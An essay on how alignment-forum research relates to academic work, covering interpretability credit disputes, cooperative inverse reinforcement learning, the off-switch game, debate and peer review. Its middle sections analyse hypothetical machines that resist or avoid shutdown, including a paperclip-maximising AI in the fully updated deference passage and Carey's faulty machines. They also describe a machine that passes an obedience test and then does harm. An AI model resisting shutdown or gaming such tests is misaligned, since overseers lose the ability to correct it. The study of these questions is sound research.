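Each *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, so 150 and 37 give the same angle and the same answer. Removing these frequencies sharply increased the network's errors, but removing random others had no effect. An expanded version appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2023. Someone tested the result with a home-made version of causal scrubbing and reported that it held up "quite well".

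Passing peer review shows that forum work can meet academic standards, but the work may still overlook earlier research. Reviewers at a general machine learning conference may not know the language model research that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

Working together seems to have done more. Geiger gave feedback on the 2023 comparison of the two tests, and Garriga-Alonso, one of its authors, had also helped to write the Redwood posts. In 2024 Chan and Geiger helped to organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a long agenda for the field by researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Its peer-reviewed version, which came out that September, lists Casper, Geiger, Nanda and two of the Redwood team among its authors. Co-authorship does not prove that everyone has read everyone else's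 work, but Geiger could now object to a draft that ignored causal abstraction.

The MATS training programme became a main way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning, who were unlikely to know the older literature. Popular tutorials made this worse by starting their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. But the movement's money and popularity also attracted established language researchers, many of whom began to call their own work mechanistic. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe thought the label had spread to all of interpretability research.

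There has been less contact through specialised venues. Forum researchers who wanted peer review mostly submitted to general machine learning conferences or started new workshops. They seldom submitted to language-processing venues, where reviewers were most likely to recognise an old idea. Nanda conceded this at a 2023 panel. One deterrent was the language-processing venues' preprint policy, which they have since relaxed.

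## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: academic work before forum readers

Interpretability specialists complained that forum researchers had ignored their work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell complained instead that forum readers had paid a great deal of attention to one of his ideas, but that nearly all of them had misunderstood it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) passed peer review at NeurIPS. Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it with Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Russell, the best known of the four, founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Because forum readers were criticising a claim made by academics, the case tests how good forum criticism is.

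### A game with a hidden goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out someone's goals from their behaviour. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a person and a machine play a game in which both get the same payoff, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

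Suppose a baker values a cake at 0.52 and a loaf at 0.48. She can make two cakes, two loaves or one of each. A machine that has no information about her tastes watches her, then makes 20 cakes, 20 loaves or 12 of each. If she considered only her own baking, she would make two cakes, worth 1.04. The machine would then learn that she prefers cakes but not by how much, so its best choice would be 20 cakes, worth 10.4. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the machine infers that she likes both about equally, it will make 12 of each, worth 12. Her own baking is worth 0.04 less to her, but the machine's is worth 1.6 more.

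According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the 2016 paper proved that behaviour which is best for a person acting alone is not best in this game. The person should instead teach the machine, which should expect this. The paper also reduced the game to a standard problem with a single decision-maker, but the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person did teach.

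Researchers are still proving results about such games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a machine can learn from someone who acts as if alone. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that a person specifically wants coffee or that they would be just as happy with tea. When the person makes coffee, the probability of the first rises only to two thirds, however rational the person is.

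### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, applies the idea to a machine that people may want to turn off. The machine is considering an action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to allow the action or switch the machine off. It is trying to do what the person values, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

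Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. An informed person would allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so letting them decide gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a separate rule about obedience.

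The paper states two assumptions, that the machine is uncertain about what the person wants and that the person is somewhat rational. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, letting them decide has an expected value of 6 − 10*e*, so deferring is only better than acting when *e* is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the machine should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine's own best guess.

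The advantage of deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting gives 9.8 and asking a perfect judge gives 9.9. Asking a person who errs 2% of the time gives only 9.7.

### Fully updated deference

The forum's main objection starts from this shrinking advantage. LessWrong's reference page on *updated deference* discusses telling an AI that it should let us shut it down because we know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. But the AI can do better by observing us to learn what we know. Once it has "fully updated", it has no further reason to defer. In the example, once the machine knows that the action is worth +10, acting gives 10, and asking gives the same, or less if the person might make a mistake.

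This is harmless if the machine has learned the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that relays the argument, describes an AI that has learned the wrong one. It is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it could let them, since they know the right colour. But it does better by its own standard if it resists, finds out the colour and then makes the paperclips.

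Russell answered in the same post that such an AI would have to start by giving zero probability to every goal except paperclips. He said an AI that still gave the true goal some probability would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find any worth the effort, which can happen before it is certain. He expected that any learning rule people now know how to write would by then have settled on something far from human values. The blog's author thought the disagreement was about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody could correct.

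Russell also argued that having an AI learn goals is real progress, just as writing a program to find square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that this helps build an AI so good that nobody would need to stop it, but denied that it helps with an AI that turns out to be wrong.

Both men's arguments hold under their own assumptions. The off-switch result applies to a machine that has the right beliefs about which goals are possible, and the objection is about a machine that doesn't. The objection therefore limits how far the result applies to real machines, but it doesn't show a mistake in the mathematics.

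Russell also said that an AI might have a goal 0.1% different from ours and still give people at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. That depends on how one measures the difference. According to Hadfield-Menell's summary, his later paper "Consequences of Misaligned AI" shows that optimising even a slightly incomplete goal without limits can come close to minimising what people value.

### Carey's sign error

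*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), funded by MIRI, turned the worry about wrong beliefs into worked examples. In the first, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the user, with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. The user knows which case applies and tells the machine what to do. But one machine in ten has a plus sign in its code instead of a minus sign, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the user says. The user therefore loses 50 one time in twenty, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can make up for on average.

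Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. If the designers force the machine to obey, a simple strategy gives the user an average of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid situations where the switch works, the user again loses on average. Carey also tried rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, a machine with no fault shuts down too. If the reward only makes up for what the machine expects to lose, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch makes the machine avoid it.

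Hadfield-Menell later called Carey's paper a long, complicated way to introduce new assumptions, and said that it "wouldn't get past peer review anywhere and shouldn't". He described it as a 2018 workshop paper, but it seems to have been published at the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which is peer-reviewed. He was right that Carey had changed the assumptions, but changing them is how researchers find out which ones a guarantee depends on.

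He had a more specific complaint about the treatment of "Should Robots be Obedient?", a 2017 paper he had written with Smitha Milli and others. That paper analyses what happens when a machine has the wrong model of what people care about. But Carey's introduction presents such errors as a departure from the paper's set-up, so a reader might think that Milli and her colleagues had not considered them.

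Carey's introduction is misleading, but Carey had not overlooked the earlier work, and later discusses its proposed test for detecting a wrong model. In that test, the machine obeys every order for a trial period. After that, it can use its own judgement if its model predicted the orders accurately, and otherwise it keeps obeying. Carey describes a machine that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the test and then does harm.

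Carey ends by suggesting that one could probably describe a system with a small, reliable shutdown module within the CIRL framework. Carey thus uses the framework to state a problem precisely, which is what Hadfield-Menell says he intended it for.

### The exchange on Twitter

Hadfield-Menell made these complaints in a five-day Twitter exchange, mainly with LessWrong's Oliver Habryka. It probably took place in 2025, since one participant mentioned the roughly two years since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

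Hadfield-Menell said that CIRL was a language for being precise about a class of alignment problems that people could probably solve. He meant it to help researchers compare ideas, and had never called it a solution or claimed that it covered every alignment problem. The strongest claim he could find in the off-switch paper was that an appropriate level of uncertainty about goals leads to safer designs. Yet for ten years people from the forum community had come to his lab and approached him at conferences to persuade him that CIRL didn't solve alignment, which he already believed. He wished they had accepted that uncertainty about goals was important but not enough, and then worked on it.

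Habryka replied that the forum had not neglected the idea, counting more than 100 LessWrong posts and at least 500 comments on it. He had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject. He thought it was reasonable that people had responded to Russell rather than Hadfield-Menell, because Russell was far more prominent, had written a popular book and had promoted CIRL as the new framework for developing AI, while Hadfield-Menell had never explained his own view on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there. He said he had stayed away because he expected a hostile reception, and that he had spent many hours explaining the idea in person.

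They also disagreed about how to judge a paper, which Hadfield-Menell wanted critics to do by the claims in it. He argued that if a company's publicists exaggerate a method, critics should blame the publicists and still consider the method. Habryka said he would use everything the authors had said, because readers can rarely tell from a formal framework alone why they should care about it. Habryka's approach is reasonable for deciding whether to work on CIRL, but it doesn't justify telling one author that he is wrong about something only his co-author said.

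Lawrence Chan, a former graduate student at CHAI, thought each side was partly right. He agreed that Russell had spoken more often and in different terms, and that Hadfield-Menell had not posted. But he didn't think the forum had engaged well or charitably, and guessed that the median commenter had not read the paper. Hadfield-Menell had explained his view to Chan several times since about 2017, and Chan regretted never writing it up. He estimated that spending about 25 hours applying CIRL to proposals that forum readers already cared about could have improved the discussion a lot.

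Chan also said academics had made the same mistake. Many later papers treated CIRL as an algorithm, including some from CHAI. Peer reviewers had criticised one CHAI paper about frameworks as though it were about an algorithm, and Chan called the rate at which reviewers understood the distinction "embarrassingly low". This contradicts Hadfield-Menell's claim that academics in general had understood the idea.

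After talking to another former CHAI student, Habryka eventually conceded that he had missed something useful in the off-switch paper. He also agreed that Hadfield-Menell's version had received little attention, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell didn't read this message, which began by disputing his account of academic norms, a subject he said he had not wanted to debate.

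### The anonymous economist

Hadfield-Menell had begun the exchange with a story about an economist who, in the early days of the field, published a paper on alignment and then posted about it on LessWrong. Some readers could have taken the paper to mean that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky thought. It argued that a certain result followed from certain assumptions. According to Hadfield-Menell, the commenters attacked the assumptions and nobody discussed the theory. The economist asked him what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again.

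Nobody can check this story, because Hadfield-Menell thought it would be wrong to identify the economist and gave no name, title or link. Habryka guessed that it left something out. Without the post, a reader can't tell whether the commenters ignored the argument or made a fair point about an important assumption.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong, gave an example that people could check. He had co-written a post that assumed different parts of the alignment problem interact strongly, and Yudkowsky's reply opened with "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit thought the reply never seriously considered what would follow if that assumption were true. Habryka found the reply rude but did not think it made that error. Kulveit added that the reply's score on the Alignment Forum was only 1 before he linked to it, which suggested that experienced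 users had voted it down.

### Which claim the critics answered

The evidence for hostility is mostly private. Hadfield-Menell's account of ten years of conversations is credible, and Chan and others had seen similar misunderstandings, but there is no transcript. Habryka's evidence came from the website, where Hadfield-Menell had not taken part, so much of the time the two were talking about different events.

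The main objection was sound, and many of Russell's students apparently agreed with it. Chan reported that a CHAI graduate student had informally surveyed the others and found that two thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. The objection was also a fair answer to some public claims. Habryka quoted a statement from Russell or his colleagues that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". That is too strong, because a machine that isn't sure whether an action is worth 5 or 10 gains nothing by asking when the answer will be yes either way. In the earlier example, a person who errs 45% of the time makes asking worse than acting, although the machine is still uncertain. The off-switch paper had included an assumption about the person, which the quoted statement leaves out.

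So the critics' objections to the claim were mostly right, but they wrongly attributed it to Hadfield-Menell, and the 2016 papers had not made it. They could have avoided this mistake without leaving the forum, because Rohin Shah had written in a LessWrong series that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system" and had linked to an interview in which Hadfield-Menell made much the same point. Hadfield-Menell in turn oversimplified the critics' position when he said they could not give up the assumption that advanced AI is perfectly rational and has full information about its own goal. But Yudkowsky's reply to Russell had required only that the AI stop expecting useful evidence.

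The case doesn't show forum readers being lenient, but they may have been tougher on this idea because it was optimistic. Carey's critique came ten months after the off-switch paper, whereas the false claim about coherence theorems, which supported the view that AI is dangerous, lasted almost six years. Hadfield-Menell and Michael Cohen both suspected that the forum resists results that make alignment look easier. Cohen had designed an agent with a proof that it would regard human extinction as the worst outcome, and found little interest in it. Habryka thought Cohen's paper was simply very dense, and said that equally dense papers with gloomier conclusions also attract few readers. Two cases can't settle whether the forum is tougher on optimistic ideas, especially since the two errors were not equally easy to find.

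Hadfield-Menell stayed away, so nobody knows how LessWrong would have received him. Habryka's guess that it would have gone well is no easier to check than the economist's story. But an author who doesn't take part can't correct a misreading, and more than 100 posts did not make up for that. Hadfield-Menell said the experience still affects how much he cites LessWrong and whether he recommends it to his students.

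## How much of the literature to search before writing

Chan guessed that the typical forum critic of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had not read the paper. In several other disputes, an author had missed or ignored earlier work, which critics such as Casper treat as a fault. Some forum writers disagree and think an author can write first and let readers supply the references.

### Reading first

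Rediscovery duplicates effort and denies credit to whoever published first, though credit matters less to people who mainly want the problem solved. Missing a counterexample or repeating a known mistake is worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a paper warning that research on "scheming" AI systems could go wrong through confirmation bias and insularity, as research on ape language did 50 years ago.

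A field also struggles to accumulate results if its members don't build on each other's work. Ideally, four times as many good researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Some alignment researchers complain that this doesn't happen, because each ambitious newcomer starts a separate programme that does little to help the others. If each programme takes 30 years, running ten in parallel still takes 30 years.

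The usual defence is that nobody knows which research programme will work. Suppose each takes 30 years on average and has the same chance of succeeding in any year, however long it has run. The first of ten independent programmes will succeed after about three years on average, as fast as if all ten teams had combined their efforts perfectly. This is a good argument for exploring different directions, but it doesn't apply to ten people who unknowingly explore the same one.

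### Writing first

The EA Forum discussion *Ah, but should you familiarize yourself with the literature* includes an argument by analogy with bagging, a machine learning method that trains many models on different samples of the data and combines their predictions. This often works better than training one complex model on all the data, and a reasonably informed crowd with varied perspectives might likewise do better than people who have all read the same papers. The opening post adds that highly creative computer scientists often describe reinventing things from scratch.

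Combining opinions cancels only the errors that people don't share. A commenter imagined a crowd guessing the weight of a large object that only a few experts know is hollow. If everyone else assumes it is solid, averaging their guesses won't correct the mistake. Forum writers who skip the academic literature still read each other's posts, so they may share assumptions too.

Transformer reports that safety researchers are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many are close friends, colleagues or partners. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team, said that it was "just so much easier" to deal with people he already knew. This evidence from interviews makes it less likely that researchers' errors are independent, though it doesn't show that any particular idea is wrong.

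One opponent of writing before reading the literature argued that most uninformed posts are not creative and "simply miss key considerations", and that readers with little time would give up on a forum that made them search for the occasional insight. The other side answered that someone who doesn't know the standard considerations can still notice a new one, so perhaps people should treat such posts as raw material and draw conclusions later. Both sides relied mostly on anecdotes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that a newcomer sometimes solves a problem others have worked on for months, but stories like this leave out the newcomers who got nowhere.

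Writing before searching the literature also relies on later corrections to undo mistakes. A commenter who had studied misinformation cited experiments in which people kept relying on retracted information even when they remembered the retraction. Warning people specifically about this effect reduced it, and also giving them another explanation reduced it further, but even the two together didn't eliminate it. The experiments didn't test forum posts, but they give some reason to doubt that a "low confidence" label or a reference in the comments fully undoes a mistake.

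Another commenter suggested a sensible compromise. A quick, tentative idea needs little reading, but someone who spends many hours on a confident post that disagrees with experts should read their work closely and perhaps talk to one.

### What a search is worth

If a search takes *C* hours and has a probability *p* of finding a result that saves *S* hours, it saves time on average when *p* × *S* is greater than *C*. The numbers below are illustrative.

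Suppose a careful search takes 8 hours and has a 20% chance of finding a result that would save 60 hours of work. The search saves 0.2 × 60 = 12 hours on average, so it is worth doing. For a post that takes only 5 hours to write, the expected saving is at most 1 hour, so the search is not worth doing.

AI models make searching faster. They may also help find ideas that go by other names, because an author can describe a concept without knowing what another field calls it. Someone working on natural latents, for example, would be unlikely to search for "common information". Suppose an AI search takes an hour, including the time to open and check the papers, and finds 60% of what a careful search would. It saves 0.12 × 60 = 7.2 hours on average, or 6.2 hours after subtracting the hour spent searching, compared with a net saving of 4 hours for the careful search.

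If the AI search finds nothing, a careful search still has a 9% chance of finding something (0.08 ÷ 0.88). On average, it would save the author about 5.5 hours but take 8. If missing the result would also waste 200 hours of readers' time, the careful search would save the author and readers about 24 hours in total. Authors who count only their own time will therefore search too little, for the same reason that they publish too little.

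The 60% is an assumption, and how often a real search succeeds depends on the tool and the subject. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured a much simpler tool. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers they cited, using titles and abstracts. With an AUC of 0.75, it ranked a random alignment paper above a random cited one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't tell us how accurate a language model is in 2026. The classifier also looked for papers on the same subject, which is easier than recognising the same theorem under another name.

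Writers sometimes omit related work that they already know or could find quickly. A LessWrong reader needed only about 15 minutes to find Fisher's paper on dispositions, and Redwood's researchers already knew the work they failed to cite.

### Four neglected literatures

In *Alignment Gaps* (2024), an Ericsson employee listed academic research that alignment researchers had overlooked or could use more. The post covered four topics:

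- Mechanistic interpretability could use formal verification, which translates a network into logical formulas and proves, for example, that every input in one set produces an output in another.
- AI safety via debate could use formal argumentation games, which have exact rules for what speakers may say and how they win.
- Value alignment could use computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.
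- Cooperative AI could use research on algorithmic fairness, though the post praised the main paper on cooperative AI for its review of other related work.

The post described itself as a quick survey biased towards formal methods. It argued that the academic work was relevant but did not explain in detail how that work would solve alignment problems. It also said verification tools can check networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds, but its source for this was a personal communication, and leading language models are far larger.

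### Debate and argumentation games

The most specific complaint concerned *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), an OpenAI preprint. It proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which was more truthful and useful. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

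Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard questions if both debaters play perfectly. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among about a million numbers, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is too, and Bob disputes that one. After about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. This kind of debate can answer any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

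When the 2018 preprint appeared, researchers on argumentation had been studying formal debates for about two decades. The rules of these debates specify who may speak, which moves are legal (such as asserting, challenging or conceding) and what counts as winning. Some also keep track of a speaker's *commitments*, the claims the speaker has to stand by. According to *Alignment Gaps*, the preprint mentioned none of this work, although others later used similar tools to formalise its proposal.

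An early follow-up helps show how much this mattered. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, developed a mathematical model of debate and did consult the argumentation literature, where they found a 2006 paper by Henry Prakken particularly suitable. Commitments seemed to them critical to the success of debate, and they thought a more realistic model would need Prakken's "effect rules", which specify how each argument changes what a speaker is committed to.

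Kovařík and Carey found the extensive literature that followed a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung less relevant. Dung represented arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows, and asked which arguments could be accepted together. Suppose Bob recommends a holiday in Bali and Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time. If Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and nobody attacks this answer, Alice's objection fails and Bob's recommendation can be accepted again. Kovařík and Carey set this approach aside because it focuses on reasoning in which people can retract claims, and because it takes the arguments and their structure as given. They wanted to study how arguments relate to facts about the world, such as whether the faster passport service exists.

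The second reason is persuasive because the safety proposal depends on true answers winning. Irving and his co-authors therefore missed useful work on commitments, but their main claim and PSPACE result were not rediscoveries, since neither *Alignment Gaps* nor Kovařík and Carey identified an earlier version of either.

Research on mediation has since suggested a different change to debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the source of their disagreement and allowed each to adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then judged the discussion. On expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. One of the two initial answers was always right and the other wrong, so standard debate did no better than picking between them at random.

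This is a substantial improvement for models that make honest mistakes. But Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and said that both methods are vulnerable to a dishonest model. Their result therefore shows that older research can improve an oversight method, but it doesn't show that mediation can catch the dishonest models that debate was meant to expose.

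### Which related work to cite

A commenter on *Alignment Gaps* was glad to learn about argumentation games, but compared parts of the post to asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite research on mice. Psychologists should know that such research exists, but not every paper needs a paragraph about it. Likewise, a paper on neural networks can reasonably leave out work on interpreting decision trees.

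The post's author replied that writers don't have to cite everything generally relevant, but should do a quick search for similar keywords. If they find something closely related, they can mention it, explain why it doesn't apply, or use it and show where it fails. Even a brief mention lets someone else follow up the connection. Kovařík and Carey needed only a few sentences to explain why they set Dung's approach aside.

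This is a modest demand, and it answers most of the objection about mice. It also fits Wentworth's view that making work defensible too early wastes effort, since an author can point to a related theory without first proving how it connects to their own work. But a keyword search that would have found the work on argumentation could still miss an idea that goes by another name.

### What the counts measure

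Kirchner and colleagues tried to measure the field as a whole. In March 2022 they collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. They also found 707 alignment preprints, mainly by extending a 2020 bibliography. Combined output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400. Most researchers had written fewer than five articles, and six had written more than 60 each.

Forum posts usually had one author and almost always fewer than five, whereas some preprints had more than 60. Part of the difference arose because the forum didn't let all its users list co-authors until 2019. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work as preprints, so the rigor objection mainly concerns theoretical work. Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 articles in the cluster on theoretical foundations.

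The number of preprints found depended heavily on the search. At first, preprints seemed to fall sharply after 2019, but Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent ones. They ran their classifier on a large collection of AI preprints and added 4,621, more than six times the original number. With these included, preprints seemed to be growing as fast as forum posts. Some of the additions were probably irrelevant, given the classifier's accuracy, but the original bibliography was evidently incomplete.

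Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether safety researchers write papers with people in AI ethics, who work on present harms such as bias. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, far more than expected by chance. Over 85% of the connections between the fields came from 5% of papers.

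The separation isn't complete, since about half of these authors had published work that matched keywords from both fields. The study also excluded preprints and forum posts, and did not examine links with statistics or economics. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors instead of citations because they considered citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence, but people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

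None of these counts measures quality, since the number of authors doesn't determine whether a proof is correct or whether an older theorem was overlooked. Citations wouldn't measure it either, since MIRI's researchers cited a paper on delayed feedback but misread its main theorem. To find out how common rediscovery is, someone would have to choose posts at random and ask specialists in the relevant fields to look for earlier versions of the posts' results.

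## Whether forum comments can replace outside review

Journals expect specialist reviewers to look for earlier versions of a result, find errors, and make authors answer criticism. The reviewers' verdict should also help readers who can't judge the work for themselves. Forum comments sometimes serve all these purposes, so whether they can replace peer review depends on how often each does.

### The argument for open discussion

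Wei Dai, who developed a decision theory related to functional decision theory on LessWrong and earlier mailing lists, argued for forums in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017). In his account, every specialist in a subject can see all the new work on a forum, and only one of them has to notice a promising post and point it out to the others. Critics also comment in public, so careless criticism can hurt their reputation. Readers from other fields can rely on the votes and the specialists' comments.

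This is a good argument about finding promising work, which one enthusiast can do, but a weaker one about finding errors. Suppose 20 people are able to check a proof, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody checks it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Readers who see no criticism can't tell whether the experts found nothing wrong or never looked. An editor who recruits two of the 20 at least knows that somebody has agreed to read the proof.

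Some of Dai's readers raised practical objections. One said that academics had given up separating cranks from serious contributors because it took so much effort, and that they had stopped trying on LessWrong too. Dai suggested that busy academics could read only posts with many votes or with praise from people they trust. That would save them time, but somebody else would have to discover the unknown authors. Another reader had published an article in which two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. The journal had required each reviewer to answer set questions and write a couple of pages, and the reader thought the reviewers might have ignored the same article online.

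When someone proposed awarding grants based on mailing list discussions, Dai answered that online discussion probably works well partly because no money depends on it, and that if funders relied on it, participants would have a reason to promote their friends and attack their rivals.

### The argument for journals

Michael Cohen, whose agent design drew little interest on the forum, argued that votes and comments do not amount to peer review. Commenters often lack expertise, and they can't stop publication, so authors take them less seriously. If an author and a critic still disagree after six levels of replies, the post stays up and hardly anyone reads the argument. Cohen admitted that he didn't know which of these differences mattered. His main argument was that many communities have looked for good ways to establish the truth together, and that almost every academic discipline settled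 on peer review. He thought a small group of clever people should not expect to do better by reasoning from first principles.

Convention is some evidence for peer review, but universities also use publications to decide whom to hire and promote, so it could have spread without being the best way to find errors. Cohen also defined peer review broadly enough to include general relativity, because the physicists who could understand it came to accept it. By that standard, a forum would qualify if enough experts read a post and agreed. He was more persuasive in answering the common excuse that ordinary reviewers would not understand arguments about dangerous AI. His own paper arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone under certain conditions had passed peer review at a venue backed by AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers. The most popular reply disputed his account of how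 forum readers had treated another of his results, and he answered that its errors were easy to verify.

In 2023 the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the effective altruism movement, compared forum comments with peer review stage by stage and found the comments a poor substitute at each. He cited a survey in which 89% of researchers said that peer review had improved their last published paper. He also cited Card and DellaVigna's study of four leading economics journals, which found that papers with stronger referee recommendations later received more citations. But citations measure attention more than correctness, and researchers who have built careers on peer review may overrate it.

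One author who had received both kinds of criticism disagreed with Thorstad. Peer reviewers missed what turned out to be the strongest objection to his paper, that a trend he described as exponential was growing faster than exponentially. Only people on LessWrong and Twitter mentioned it. He thought neither set of comments was better in every way. This is a single paper, but it suggests that a journal's reviewers and a forum's readers find different faults.

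### How many errors reviewers find

Several medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In a 2008 trial, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent three papers, each with nine major methodological errors, to 607 BMJ reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and training helped only slightly. A decade earlier, William Baxt and colleagues had sent an invented paper to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. About two thirds of those who reviewed it missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

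A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors catches 29% of them. If reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of catching each error, two would catch 49% and three would catch 64%. The real figures are probably lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. These trials involved medical papers, so they don't show how often mathematicians find a gap in a proof.

A more encouraging result comes from a simplified experiment reported in Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016), where accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after people reviewed one another's solutions to problems. This shows how much a second reader can help when someone arranges for one, which can be done without a journal.

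Adam Mastroianni has called peer review a "failed experiment" because it doesn't catch bad research. According to Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review*, which disputes this view, he suggested that scientists might do better to post their papers online and let people review them there. The trials with planted errors support his criticism, but they support his alternative only if online readers catch more errors than peer reviewers do.

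*Nature* tested open comment for four months in 2006. It invited authors whose papers were going through ordinary review to also post them for public comment, and about 5% agreed. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, 33 of the 71 posted papers received no comments, and the comments on the others were few and unhelpful. Those 38 papers received 92 comments, more than half of them on eight papers.

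Kent Anderson, who wrote the blog's account, thought the main problem was incentives. Scientists who notice a flaw in someone's study get more credit for publishing a better study than for pointing out the flaw, and a public comment might give a rival the idea for that better study. But when Anderson ran an early system of online letters at a medical journal, a memorable statistical correction came from a grocery store clerk, whom no editor would have thought to ask. Open comment can therefore find errors that a journal's reviewers would not, but it can't guarantee that anyone will look for them.

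LessWrong gives its users more reason to comment than *Nature* did, since they earn karma and many enjoy arguing, so *Nature*'s figures probably understate what a forum can do. But attention on LessWrong is uneven too, and few posts get a written review even in the site's yearly Review.

In 2021 Adam Shimi and two colleagues tried to fill this gap by writing full reviews of Alignment Forum posts. When they asked people which posts to review, one reader urged them to get each author's permission as well. The reader said that some accomplished researchers already avoided posting for fear of damaging their reputations, and that an author's friends would actually read these reviews. The organisers agreed that they should at least tell authors beforehand, but they thought anyone who posts where other researchers are expected to respond would value a thoughtful review. Both sides had a point, since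 researchers will post fewer rough ideas if reviewers treat each one as a finished paper.

Rohin Shah doubted that typical forum commenters could judge technical details. He also thought that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix the weaknesses he saw in alignment posts. Another participant replied that reviewers only had to make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated the requirement, but he still didn't expect forum reviewers to catch much. The reply is also a good argument for reviewers from outside the community, such as statisticians, who may know less about alignment than the author but are less likely to share the author's assumptions.

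### Earlier work, answers and verdicts

An editor can look for a reviewer in the older field that a paper may have overlooked, whereas a forum post gets that review only if someone from the field happens to read it and comment. The editor's choice of reviewer still matters a great deal. Only one of the two outside reviewers of MIRI's preprint on delayed feedback pointed out the missing literature.

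Journals have a clearer advantage in making authors respond. Schwarz could ask for major revisions to the paper on functional decision theory, while the authors were free to ignore the forum's objections. But a journal's power to demand changes mostly ends on publication, whereas a forum author can correct a post the same day, as Thornley did when a commenter found a mistake in his rule for incomplete preferences. Everyone who follows the old link will see the correction.

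Peer review judges quality less reliably than many outsiders assume. In 2014 NeurIPS sent 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two independent committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%. The 2021 organisers concluded that rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers, as in 2014.

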